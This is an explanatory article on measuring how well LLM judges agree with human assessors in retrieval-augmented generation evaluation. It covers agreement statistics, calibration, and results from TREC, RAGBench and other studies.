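Kappa can fall when one label is much more common than the other, even if the judge's accuracy on each label stays the same. A judge that correctly labels 92% of grounded answers and 92% of ungrounded ones has a kappa of 0.84 if 50% of the answers are ungrounded, 0.65 if 10% are, and 0.29 if 2% are. Raw agreement is 92% in all three cases. Medical statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and according to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, it tends to appear once one label accounts for more than about 60% of cases.

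Gwet's coefficients are the usual remedy. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, pairs of clinicians agreed on at least 88% of diagnoses of schizoid personality disorder. One pair had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757, which are "moderate" and "substantial" on the scale commonly used for kappa. But *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* cautions that this scale was made for kappa and is inappropriate for AC1, which is often higher than kappa for the same labels.

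The remedy has a serious drawback for groundedness. In the table, AC1 is 0.91 for the shop's judge and 0.89 for one that catches no ungrounded answers. When nearly all answers are grounded, AC1 stays high even if the judge misses the few that aren't, and catching those is the reason for having a judge.

The best-known case for Gwet's coefficient in RAG comes from legal research. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025), a Bloomberg study, used 117 real queries from lawyers and librarians. Human raters and six now-dated language models rated the relevance of the retrieved passages from 1 to 4. These are the results for three of the models.

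| Judge | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha | AC2 (quadratic) | Kendall's tau |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Mistral | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o's agreement with people could be fair or very good, depending on the statistic. Much of the difference comes from near misses, such as a 3 against a 4, which plain kappa treats as complete disagreement but quadratic AC2 penalizes very little. Llama 2 ranked last of the six judges on raw agreement and kappa but second on tau, so it ordered passages much as people did but gave them different scores.

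Pradhan and colleagues conclude that alpha can mislead when labels are skewed, and they recommend AC2 together with rank correlations. Their mathematical argument is the same as the kappa paradox. If 90% of ratings fall in one category, chance agreement approaches 1 and the coefficient shrinks. Their experiment is weaker support because the strong skew they report is in hallucination ratings (skewness of 3.7 and 5.1), while their table of coefficients covers search relevance. GPT-4o also came first on all seven of their statistics, so they would have picked the same judge using any of them.

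Researchers at Meta prefer to drop agreement coefficients. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) describe a test set in which 83 of 1,000 responses break a safety rule. Judge A catches 63 of them and raises 133 false alarms, while Judge B catches 47 and raises 69. B scores higher on accuracy (0.90 to 0.85) and on F1, but A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75).

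Their argument for A is about comparing systems. If a judge makes errors at the same rates on two systems, the gap it reports between them is

reported gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

The multiplier is Youden's J, and balanced accuracy always ranks judges in the same order as J. The shop's judge has a J of 0.38, so if one chatbot gives ungrounded answers 10 percentage points more often than another, the judge will report a gap of less than 4 points. A higher J makes real differences easier to detect. In a simulation of 100,000 scenarios, choosing a judge by balanced accuracy yielded the one that ranked systems best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

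Still, about two thirds of A's alarms are false, so a team that has to read every flagged response might sensibly choose B. If a developer publishes the four counts, readers can make that choice themselves, which they can't do from a single coefficient.

### 54 judges against three people

The largest recent comparison of this kind for RAG is NVIDIA's *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025). Three trained annotators scored each of 1,994 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer, and 54 language models then did the same task using Ragas' two-prompt answer accuracy metric. The study therefore tests correctness but not groundedness.

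Each judge first had to pass a correlation test. Pearson's r, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, had to reach 0.80 between the judge's scores and the average of the three people's. 36 judges passed. But a judge that marks every answer 0.3 too low can have a nearly perfect correlation while rarely giving the right score, so Han and colleagues also calculated kappa between the judge and each person, and averaged the three values. Pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.801. The researchers converted each judge's kappa into a z-score:

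z = (κ_judge − mean κ between people) / (standard deviation of κ between people)

A judge counted as "human-like" if z was between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it was above 1. Of the 36 judges, 23 were human-like, four were super-consistent and nine failed. GPT-4o failed, with a correlation of 0.818 but a kappa of 0.728. Newer models did not reliably do better. GPT-5-chat also failed, with a kappa of 0.72, while Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, had the highest correlation (0.880) and a kappa of 0.811.

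The pass mark is less reliable than the kappas. Three people make only three pairs, so the standard deviation is calculated from just three numbers. The researchers also recalculated the human figures for each judge, so Mixtral 8x7B failed with a kappa of 0.754 while Qwen2.5 32B passed with 0.753. Narrowing the permitted range from 1 to 0.5 standard deviations cuts the number of passing judges from 27 to 18, and widening the range to 1.96 raises the number to 33.

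"Super-consistent" is also easy to misread. These four judges agreed with people more than people agreed with each other, but Han and colleagues leave open whether that is because the judges are more reliable or because they ignore real differences of opinion. A judge could also get this result by siding with the majority. If two people score an answer 1 and the third scores it 0.5, a judge that scores it 1 matches two of the three people, but only one of the three pairs of people match.

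### Good rankings from poor verdicts

A judge can rank systems perfectly and still be wrong about many individual answers. Suppose a shop tests four chatbots that give ungrounded answers 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the time. If its judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for all of them, it might flag about 6%, 10%, 14% and 17% of their answers. The order is right, so Kendall's tau at the run level is 1, but the judge still misses 60% of each chatbot's ungrounded answers. That is good enough for a researcher choosing between chatbots, at least while the judge's error rates are the same for each one, but not for a shop using the judge to block bad answers before customers see them.

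Hauck, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense built a RAG system that answers questions about the fictional world of a German role-playing game (*Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, October 2026). A large Qwen3 model graded the answers from 1 to 5, using a reference answer and the source section. To check its grades, one of the researchers re-rated 50 answers. The two ratings were identical for 66% of them and within one point for 90%.

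Kappa, calculated from their published cross-table, is 0.55. Quadratic weighting, which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, gives 0.84 for the same 50 answers. The weighted figure is useful for someone who wants to average the scores, but it hides a cluster of serious errors. The judge gave 17 answers the minimum score, and the researcher gave four of those a 3 or a 4.

One of the four answered a question about the type of dragon found in a coastal mountain range, and the reference answer was "Westwinddrachen". The system named that dragon and quoted the supporting sentence from the source. The judge gave the answer a 1, while the human reviewer gave it a 4. Under the prompt, the judge had to give a 1 to any answer that appeared to contradict the reference, and Hauck and colleagues suspect that the answer's extra framing sentence triggered this rule.

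They consider the judge good enough to rank their configurations, but not to separate near-ties such as 3.718 and 3.701. That seems fair for averages over 585 questions. It's harder to say how good 66% is, because only one person did the re-rating, so there is no rate of agreement between people to compare it with.

### Labels that people only edited

Labelling from scratch is tedious, so a study might instead show people the judge's labels and ask them to fix the mistakes. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested how this affects the labels, using a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. The annotators read quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston and chose which themes applied. Some worked alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, shown as a list, a list credited to AI, or options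 highlighted in advance.

People who saw suggestions adopted many of them, which significantly shifted the distribution of labels. When Schroeder and colleagues used those labels to grade the models, the models' measured performance rose significantly. Annotators who saw suggestions failed comprehension checks no more often than the others, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the shift. They also felt more confident in most of the comparisons. The suggestions didn't save them time. For the New York quotes, annotators averaged 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, although the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions.

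Choosing themes is more subjective than checking a refund time against a passage, so the effect may be smaller for groundedness judgments. It would probably be largest on borderline answers, where the judge's label looks plausible and a developer most needs an independent opinion.

As a safeguard, annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labelling in several languages, saw the model's labels only after making their own judgements. The model then helped to find omissions. For example, it picked up an Italian speaker's remark that something didn't look vegetarian. The annotators had missed this clue that the speaker was vegetarian.

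An expert then reviewed the cases where people and the model disagreed. This is an efficient way to find human mistakes, but the corrected labels are unsuitable for measuring agreement. The review can change a human label to match the model's, but it misses errors that the person and the model share. To get an unbiased figure, a developer can calculate agreement from the original labels or have the expert also review a random sample of the cases where people and the model agreed.

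### How sure the judge is

None of these statistics measures whether a judge's confidence matches its accuracy. A judge is calibrated if the two match at every confidence level, so that, for example, about 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) argue in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that researchers routinely rely on judges without checking their calibration.

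The shop's judge was right on 88 of its 94 "grounded" verdicts (94%) but only 4 of its 6 "ungrounded" ones (67%). If it were calibrated, it would be much less confident when marking an answer ungrounded. But raw agreement, kappa and every other figure in the table of statistics would be the same even if it reported 99% confidence every time.

The standard measure, expected calibration error, sorts verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

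ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. The judge is right 92% of the time, so reporting 99% confidence every time gives an error of 0.07. Reporting 92% every time gives an error of 0 but doesn't help find the eight mistakes. AUROC, applied to those constant confidence values, would be 0.5, no better than chance. But AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so inflating them all by the same amount leaves it unchanged, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out. A developer needs both the error and AUROC, or the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one).

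Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that judges' confidence significantly overstated how often they were right. This undermines the common practice of saving money by letting the judge decide easy cases and sending uncertain ones to people. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) explains that without calibrated confidence, a developer can't tell a solid verdict from a guess. Under this practice, the dragon answer might never have reached a human reviewer.

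Good calibration on one set of answers may not carry over to another. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that calibration is a property of a confidence measure on a particular set of questions. If half of the shop chatbot's answers were ungrounded, the judge's "grounded" verdicts would be right only 62% of the time, even if its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, so a reported confidence of 94% would be far too high. Developers can rescale a judge's confidence to match its accuracy, but *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier work on judges' confidence had not tested whether rescaling fitted on one task works on another.

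### Answers on which careful people differ

Adjudication assumes that one label is right. Suppose the chatbot writes, "You can return full-price items within 30 days." One careful person marks it grounded because the passage gives that deadline. Another marks it ungrounded because the passage also requires a receipt. Both have read the passage correctly, and a rubric that covers only whether the passage supports the answer doesn't settle their disagreement. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies such cases, in which a rater could reasonably defend more than one label.

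The usual instruction to pick a single label can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. Suppose there are 100 answers, 20 of them like the one about full-price items. People think both labels are defensible for those 20 but choose "grounded" when they have to pick. Judge X also marks all 20 as grounded, and gets 10 of the 80 clear cases wrong. Judge Y marks all 20 as ungrounded, and gets only 2 of the clear cases wrong. On the single labels, X agrees with people 90% of the time and Y 78%. If either label counts as right for the 20 ambiguous answers, X stays at 90% and Y rises to 98%.

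Guerdan and colleagues propose collecting a "response set" of every label that a rater considers reasonable. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, they found that judges selected by validating on forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges selected by their own method. Chehbouni and colleagues cite work showing that a judge's correlation with human raters can look higher than it should when those raters are very uncertain.

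Response sets take more effort to collect, and they don't help a shop that needs a firm answer about receipts. The shop can settle that question in the rubric, for example by stating that an answer is ungrounded if it omits a condition the customer must meet. If two people still disagree about the sentence on full-price items after reading that rule, one of them has made a mistake, and adjudication can find it.

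## How often do judges agree with human assessors on retrieval-augmented answers?

Judges agree with people much more often about which system is better than about whether a particular sentence has support. The largest comparisons come from TREC, where many teams answer the same questions and trained NIST assessors label the results. In the 2024 and 2025 rounds, language models graded the same results, so researchers could compare the two sets of grades.

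### GPT-4o and the assessors in 2024

The 2024 round is still worth studying because someone re-checked the disagreements, although its judge, GPT-4o, is now an old model.

*Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's citation grades with human assessors' grades on 45 runs, each consisting of one system's answers to the whole set of questions. For each sentence of an answer, the assessor and GPT-4o read the first cited passage and chose whether it gave full, partial or no support. On 22 topics, the assessors labelled 6,742 sentences from scratch and chose the same label as GPT-4o for 56% of them. The table shows the distribution of labels as percentages of all the sentences.

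| | GPT-4o: none | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: full | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assessor: none | 13.7 | 15.1 | 5.9 | 34.7 |
| Assessor: partial | 2.8 | 11.9 | 9.8 | 24.5 |
| Assessor: full | 1.5 | 8.9 | 30.4 | 40.8 |
| Total | 18.0 | 35.9 | 46.1 | 100 |

Kappa calculated from this table is about 0.33. When GPT-4o and the assessors disagreed, GPT-4o gave the higher grade 70% of the time. Of the sentences the assessors found unsupported, it marked only 39% as unsupported and rated 17% as fully supported.

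Not every generous grade was a mistake. One answer stated that Taylor Swift had become less naive and more discerning in her romantic choices as she matured. The cited passage quotes a source who thought a break-up had left her "way less naive". The assessor marked this as "no support" and GPT-4o marked it as "partial support", which seems the better label because the passage supports part of the sentence.

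On another 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. The displayed labels may not account for the whole rise, because the topics were different, but the rise is consistent with an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues in which annotators adopted many of a model's suggestions. Mild disagreements fell the most. Cases where GPT-4o chose partial support and the assessor chose none fell from 15.1% to 8.5%, while cases where GPT-4o chose full support and the assessor chose none stayed at about 6%. The assessors apparently still overruled GPT-4o when they thought it was badly wrong.

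Thakur and colleagues then sampled 537 of the disagreements, about 15 per topic, and had an independent person label them from scratch. On the topics that the assessors had labelled unaided, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31%. On the other topics, the figures were 52% and 37%. Assessors had sometimes missed a supporting statement in the middle or at the end of a long passage, and had occasionally accepted a sentence that the passage didn't support, perhaps because they knew it to be true. GPT-4o's errors included treating police and security specialists as the same thing, overlooking details at the ends of sentences, and labelling passages as partial support when they only shared a theme with the answer.

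The researchers take the result as a sign that judges can be a reliable alternative to assessors for this task. It also weakens the case for treating the assessors' labels as a gold standard. If the independent person was always right, and every label that GPT-4o and the assessors shared was also right, GPT-4o was correct about 78% of the time on the from-scratch topics and the assessors about 70%. But nobody re-checked the shared labels, so both figures could be too high, and the eight-point gap depends on one person's judgment.

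A second model cannot replace the independent person as a check on the first. When Llama 3.1 405B labelled the same disputed sentences, its kappa with GPT-4o on the from-scratch topics was 0.60, while the independent person's kappa with GPT-4o was 0.29. A developer who used one of these models to confirm the other's verdicts would have learned little about whether those verdicts were right, even though the models often agreed.

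GPT-4o agreed with the assessors far more closely on how to rank the runs than on individual labels. When the assessors worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels, Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.88 for citation precision and 0.89 for citation recall. On single topics, it averaged only 0.60 and 0.64. The run-level figures were lower (0.79 and 0.82) on the topics where the assessors had seen GPT-4o's labels, even though they agreed with its labels more often there. The most likely reason is that there were only 14 of those topics, which makes each run's average noisier.

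### Nuggets in 2024, and a taste for "partial"

GPT-4o also did the nugget grading that year, writing the lists of facts and matching them to answers. *The Great Nugget Recall* compares GPT-4o's strict vital recall with the assessors' on the same number of runs. On 36 topics, the assessors edited GPT-4o's draft nuggets and matched them to answers by hand, and run-level tau was 0.89. On 20 topics, they wrote the nuggets from scratch, and tau fell to 0.73. Having fewer topics explains part of the drop, because a 20-topic subset of the edited condition gave 0.83. The rest may come from anchoring, since an assessor who starts from the model's draft is likely to end up with a similar list.

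On single topics, tau between the fully automatic scores and the assessors' averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, depending on the condition and on whether the less important nuggets counted. Tau was higher when people controlled the nuggets and GPT-4o did only the matching. For strict vital recall with edited nuggets, the average rose from 0.49 to 0.66. So much of the disagreement on individual questions was about what a good answer should contain. The researchers call the fully automatic version inadequate for debugging individual answers.

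GPT-4o was harsher than the assessors in this task. Using the same edited nuggets, assessors found full support in the answer for 36% of them and GPT-4o for 27%. GPT-4o's more frequent use of "partial" could explain both this result and the seemingly opposite citation results. It chose "partial" for 19% of nuggets, against the assessors' 7%, and for 36% of citations, against their 25%. Changing a sentence's label from "none" to "partial" raises a citation score, but changing a nugget's label from "full" to "partial" lowers strict vital recall, which gives no credit for partial support. *The Great Nugget Recall* warns that another model or prompt might behave differently, and the next year's results confirmed this.

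### TREC 2025

For 2025 the organisers replaced short search queries with "narratives", requests of two or three sentences that ask about several things at once. Assessors graded answers to 22 of them by hand. One comparison used the same edited lists of nuggets and changed only whether assessors or GPT-4.1 matched them to the answers. Upadhyay and colleagues publish both scores for 20 runs. The table shows six of these runs, with each run's rank among the 20 in brackets.

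| Run | Strict vital recall, assessors | Strict vital recall, GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kun-Third | 0.39 (1st) | 0.48 (2nd) |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 (2nd) | 0.50 (1st) |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-selector | 0.30 (6th) | 0.46 (3rd) |
| uema2lab_base | 0.27 (9th) | 0.31 (14th) |
| KG-AG-1 | 0.26 (10th) | 0.36 (9th) |
| no-llm-refined | 0.06 (20th) | 0.12 (20th) |

GPT-4.1 scored all 20 runs higher than the assessors did, averaging 0.34 against their 0.25. Its score for the LAS agent implies that the agent covers half of the essential facts, while the assessors put it at little more than a third. In 2024, GPT-4o had been stricter than the assessors about nuggets, so a developer who raised the 2025 scores to correct for strictness would have made them less accurate.

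The increase ranged from 0.03 to 0.16 across runs, which was enough to swap the top two, lift the LAS selector three places and drop uema2lab_base five. Even so, counting the pairs of runs in the published scores gives a tau of about 0.83.

Full automation, in which models also label the documents and write the nuggets, gives about 0.80 for the same 20 runs. The scores themselves are closer to the assessors' in this version (0.43 for Kun-Third and 0.41 for the LAS agent), but that isn't evidence of better judging, because the models grade the answers against a different list of nuggets and the errors partly cancel.

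Upadhyay and colleagues find the same pattern in their own correlations, with strong agreement for whole runs and wide scatter for single narratives. For citation support, which the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B graded on 17 narratives, they similarly describe the model as a reliable surrogate for assessors at the run level. This model also scored more generously than the assessors. The best run on citation precision went from 0.84 under the assessors to 0.95 under the judge, and weaker runs often gained more. On citation recall, the run lg_nt_q4d12l3_c rose from 0.49 to 0.80, which moved it from 17th place to 6th among more than 50 runs. The ranking may be reliable as a whole, but it would have misled the team behind that run about its own system.

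Agreement was weakest on passage relevance. In a separate task in the 2025 round, systems rated how relevant a passage was to a narrative on a scale from 0 to 4, and the organisers compared those labels with the assessors'. The best submission, GPT-OSS 120B working from a list of sub-topics, matched the assessors' exact label 34% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21. GPT-5 matched 29%, with a kappa of 0.10. Another submission matched 32% but had a kappa of only 0.01, which means its agreement was barely above chance.

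Exact matching on a five-point scale is a hard test, but these labels matter beyond retrieval because the fully automatic pipeline uses them to choose which documents supply the nuggets. The labels were still good enough to rank retrieval systems. When Upadhyay and colleagues scored the retrieval runs with labels from a group of models instead of the assessors, the same two runs came first and second, and their scores changed by no more than about 0.02.

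### A track where the ranking was less secure

A related track at TREC 2025 shows that a high tau isn't guaranteed. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which systems write short English reports from news stories in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. NIST assessors wrote the nuggets, and a Llama 3 70B judge then checked whether each report covered them and whether its citations supported its sentences.

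The tau correlation between the judge's ranking of the runs and the manual ranking was 0.66 for sentence support, 0.55 for nugget coverage and 0.62 for the two combined. Lawrie and colleagues also calculated a version of tau that gives less weight to swaps between runs with nearly equal scores, since these may matter little. Its values were even lower, at 0.52, 0.42 and 0.50, so some of the swaps were between runs that the manual scores clearly separated.

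The judge also gave much higher scores than the manual assessment. The run with the best combined manual score covered 23% of the nuggets by the manual count and 50% by the judge's. Another run, which covered almost none of the nuggets, had good citations for 48% of its sentences by the manual count and 97% by the judge's.

However, the manual scores include some judgements made by a language model. An assignment error left 7,961 of the 25,032 citation judgements undone, and the organisers used GPT-5 Mini to fill them in. On a balanced sample of 1,000 judgements that assessors had made, its precision and recall were both about 0.81. Its labels produced almost the same ranking as assuming that every unjudged citation had failed, which Lawrie and colleagues take as a sign that it was strict. If they are right, some of the gap between the manual and automatic scores arises because GPT-5 Mini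 was stricter than the model behind the automatic scores.

A judge's success at one kind of grading is evidently a poor guide to its success at another. Llama 3 70B, the judge behind the weak result in RAGTIME, dates from 2024, but it was among the best of the 54 judges in NVIDIA's test, where the task was easier. There the judge had a reference answer to compare with, and Han and colleagues counted annotators' labels only after the annotators had reached 80% accuracy in a 350-task pilot. In RAGTIME the judge had to decide whether a news article supported a sentence, often across languages, and whether a report contained each of about 16 facts.

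### The same judge on twelve kinds of document

*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, October 2026) can show how much a judge's reliability depends on the subject, which TREC can't because it tests one judge on one collection at a time. Zeloni and colleagues tested two OpenAI models as groundedness judges for a system that consultants already use to decide whether a client's RAG application is ready for release. They drew 100 answers from each of the 12 datasets in RAGBench, Friel and colleagues' benchmark, with equal numbers of grounded and ungrounded answers where possible. They fixed the prompt before scoring any answers, and both judges graded the same 1,200.

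The cheap judge, gpt-4.1-nano, had an AUROC of 0.603 (95% confidence interval 0.570 to 0.634), a little better than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.783 (0.756 to 0.807). The cheap model's Matthews correlation with the reference labels never rose above 0.17 at any cut-off between "grounded" and "ungrounded" that the researchers tried.

The cheap judge's output showed no sign of this problem. Every reply had the required format, a valid score and a plausible explanation, so a developer who checked only that the judge was running would have found no fault. Zeloni and colleagues nearly missed the extent of the problem too. An earlier pilot on 300 answers gave an AUROC of 0.563, with an interval from 0.495 to 0.631, which is compatible with either a judge that is guessing or one that is slightly useful.

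GPT-4o's results varied widely across the 12 datasets, six of which are shown in the table. The last column is the Matthews correlation when the judge passes answers that score at least 0.8, the cut-off the researchers use in practice.

| Dataset | Subject | AUROC | Matthews correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CUAD | Legal contracts | 0.620 | 0.199 |
| EManual | Product manuals | 0.630 | 0.040 |
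| PubMedQA | Medical research | 0.665 | 0.311 |
| DelucionQA | A car owner's manual | 0.800 | 0.166 |
| MS MARCO | Web search | 0.859 | 0.618 |
| ExpertQA | Questions from experts | 0.883 | 0.572 |

Each dataset has only 100 answers, so the figures are rough. If half the contract answers were ungrounded, the margin of error on 0.620 is about ±0.11. The samples are too small to show whether the judge is worse on contracts or on product manuals, but the gap between contracts and expert questions is too large to be sampling noise.

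On the car manual, the judge ranked answers sensibly, with an AUROC of 0.800, but the cut-off of 0.8 was in the wrong place, so its yes-or-no verdicts were poor. A developer with some labelled examples could fix that by moving the cut-off. On the contracts, the ranking itself was bad, so no cut-off would help much.

These figures measure agreement with another model. RAGBench's reference labels come from GPT-4, and Friel and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels against human ones on only part of the data. If GPT-4 misread a contract, GPT-4o is marked right for misreading it the same way and wrong for reading it correctly. The low score on contracts could therefore reflect bad labels as well as bad judging, and lawyers would be needed to find out which.

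Allowing for that, general models have probably improved at this task since the benchmark appeared in 2024. The prompt-based judges from that time, all built on GPT-3.5, averaged between 0.56 and 0.60 across the datasets. GPT-4o averages 0.77 without training on RAGBench's labels, close to the 0.79 averaged by a small model that was trained on them. Zeloni and colleagues consider this comparison only indicative, because the older judges graded the full test sets instead of these samples.

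### Generous labels in a Brazilian audit court

Language models also tend to grade retrieval results generously outside English. In *NORMASTCU*, Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026) built a test collection from the regulations of Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts. Four of the court's auditors, who knew the documents well, graded results for 46 real search queries as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant. Three models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 Mini and the Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4) then each graded the same 812 query-document pairs with two prompts.

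The auditors rated between 57% and 67% of the documents irrelevant, while GPT-5 Mini rated 26% irrelevant. For 360 pairs, all the auditors who gave a grade chose "irrelevant". GPT-5 Mini gave the same grade to only about half of those pairs, and DeepSeek-V3.2 to about three quarters. Weighted kappa, which penalizes near misses less than larger disagreements, ranged from 0.32 to 0.53 between a model and an auditor, and from 0.55 to 0.73 between two auditors.

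Even the auditors gave opposite grades, one "irrelevant" and another "relevant", to 18% of the documents. The query "rules of procedure", for example, could refer to the court's rules, its training institute's rules, or the later acts that amended both. One reader might accept all of these as relevant, while another would accept only the court's own rules. Neither would be mistaken, because the auditors had no statement of what the searcher wanted.

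Fernandes and colleagues then ranked 15 search systems with each set of labels and compared the rankings with one based on the auditors' averaged grades, using four measures. Two depend on position. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten, and mean reciprocal rank (MRR) depends only on how high the first relevant document appears. The other two ignore position within the first ten results. Precision is the share of those ten that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that are among the ten.

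| Measure | Tau, six combinations of model and prompt |
| --- | --- |
| nDCG | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| MRR | 0.83 to 0.94 |
| Precision | 0.79 to 0.87 |
| Recall | 0.77 to 0.85 |

By a common convention, two rankings are interchangeable if their tau is at least 0.9. Most of the nDCG and MRR results reached 0.9, but none of the precision or recall results did, so the researchers recommend using the models' labels only for nDCG and MRR. That is reasonable for this collection, but the difference between the measures is less clear than the recommendation implies. DeepSeek-V3.2 with the plain prompt had a higher tau on precision (0.84) than on nDCG (0.81). Many of the confidence intervals cross 0.9, and eight of the 15 systems are variants of a single search method. Precision and recall are also unstable in a collection this small. A query has about six or seven relevant documents on average, so losing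 one from the top ten changes a system's recall a lot.

DeepSeek-V3.2 had the smallest average labelling error but did not produce the best rankings. On MRR its tau was 0.83 to 0.85, while GPT-5 Mini and Sabiazinho-4, whose labels were far more generous, reached 0.94. Errors that favour some systems over others harm a ranking, even if they are small.

The study also compares the models with a single auditor, which is a fairer test for an organisation that can afford only one. On nDCG, the two auditors who skipped 87 and 99 of the pairs produced rankings with a tau of just 0.54, well below every model, but missing labels distort a ranking however good the remaining labels are. The two who graded nearly everything scored 0.92 and 0.94, as good as the best models or slightly better. Each auditor also had an advantage over the models, because the reference ranking includes the auditor's own grades.

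### Choosing between systems, and trusting a score

The evidence is strongest for using a judge to choose between systems that are clearly different. In the TREC 2025 nugget scores, the assessors put 113 of the 190 pairs of runs more than 0.06 apart. GPT-4.1 put all 113 in the same order as the assessors, and so did the fully automatic version. GPT-4.1 reversed 14 of the 77 closer pairs. A developer comparing two retrievers can probably trust a wide gap, but a gap of 0.02 on the same measure is too small to base a choice on.

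The 0.06 figure comes from that judge, those narratives and those 20 runs, and RAGTIME shows that the ranking can be much worse elsewhere. The figure is also a difference between the assessors' scores, which a developer using only a judge doesn't have. GPT-4.1 scored uema2lab_base 0.05 lower than KG-AG-1, while the assessors scored it 0.01 higher.

These studies provide much less support for quoting a judge's score as a fact about a system, as in "our assistant supports 80% of what it says". The judges usually scored too high, by anything from a few points to a factor of two, but GPT-4o scored too low on nuggets in 2024, so no single correction would have worked for all of them. A developer who needs the true rate has to label a sample of the system's own answers and measure the judge's errors on it.

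Judging individual answers is even harder. With an AUROC of 0.783, GPT-4o would score an ungrounded answer above a grounded one roughly one time in five, and closer to two times in five on contracts. That may be good enough to choose which answers a person should read first, but not to release answers without human review.

All of these judges are weaker than the best models of December 2026. Newer models may well agree with assessors more often, but this isn't certain, since GPT-5 did worse than the smaller GPT-OSS 120B at labelling passages for TREC. Closer agreement also wouldn't necessarily mean that a judge is more accurate, because the assessors were wrong more often than the judge on the sentences that the independent person re-checked in 2024.

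## What changes a verdict when the quality of the answer has not changed?

Agreement figures like those from TREC usually describe one run of one judge with one prompt. If a developer runs the judge again, rewords its instructions, replaces it with a newer model or swaps the order of two answers, some verdicts change even though the answers are the same. Anyone who compares scores from different weeks or teams needs to know how large these changes are.

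### Grading the same answer again

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each with the same prompt and settings. They treated each run as a separate rater, so Krippendorff's alpha, which usually measures agreement between raters, measured how far each judge agreed with itself. In the task closest to groundedness, the judge decided whether news summaries from SummaC were consistent with their articles. One summary, for example, says that a whale spotted off Australia has been captured off the Western Isles, which the article doesn't mention. In another task, the judge read general chat conversations from MT-Bench and picked the better of two models or declared a tie.

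| Judge | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, chat | Accuracy on summaries, one run | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The accuracy figures are balanced accuracy against human labels. Qwen3 was the most consistent judge on both tasks, but it gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the chat conversations. Neither collection includes repeat labels from the same person, so nobody knows how consistent each human grader was.

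Haldar and Hockenmaier's figures support a weaker claim than their conclusion that turning off sampling, the random choice of words, makes a judge less accurate. Compared with a single sampled run, accuracy falls by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, and Llama's accuracy varied by more than that from run to run (a standard deviation of about 2 points). Most of the loss they report is relative to the majority vote, which is 1.2 to 2.5 points more accurate than a single run.

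Voting across repeated runs of a judge helps only to the extent that the runs make different mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had Qwen3 1.7B vote repeatedly on LLMBar, a set of paired answers designed to mislead judges. Accuracy was 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five. For the Qwen3 judges, the runs' errors had a correlation of at least 0.94, where 1 would mean every run failed on the same items.

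Setting the temperature to zero makes verdicts steadier but not fully repeatable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), this setting cut the flip rate, a measure of how often verdicts change between runs, from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *Jagged Judges* (2026) reports 2–9% for frontier judges in similar tests.

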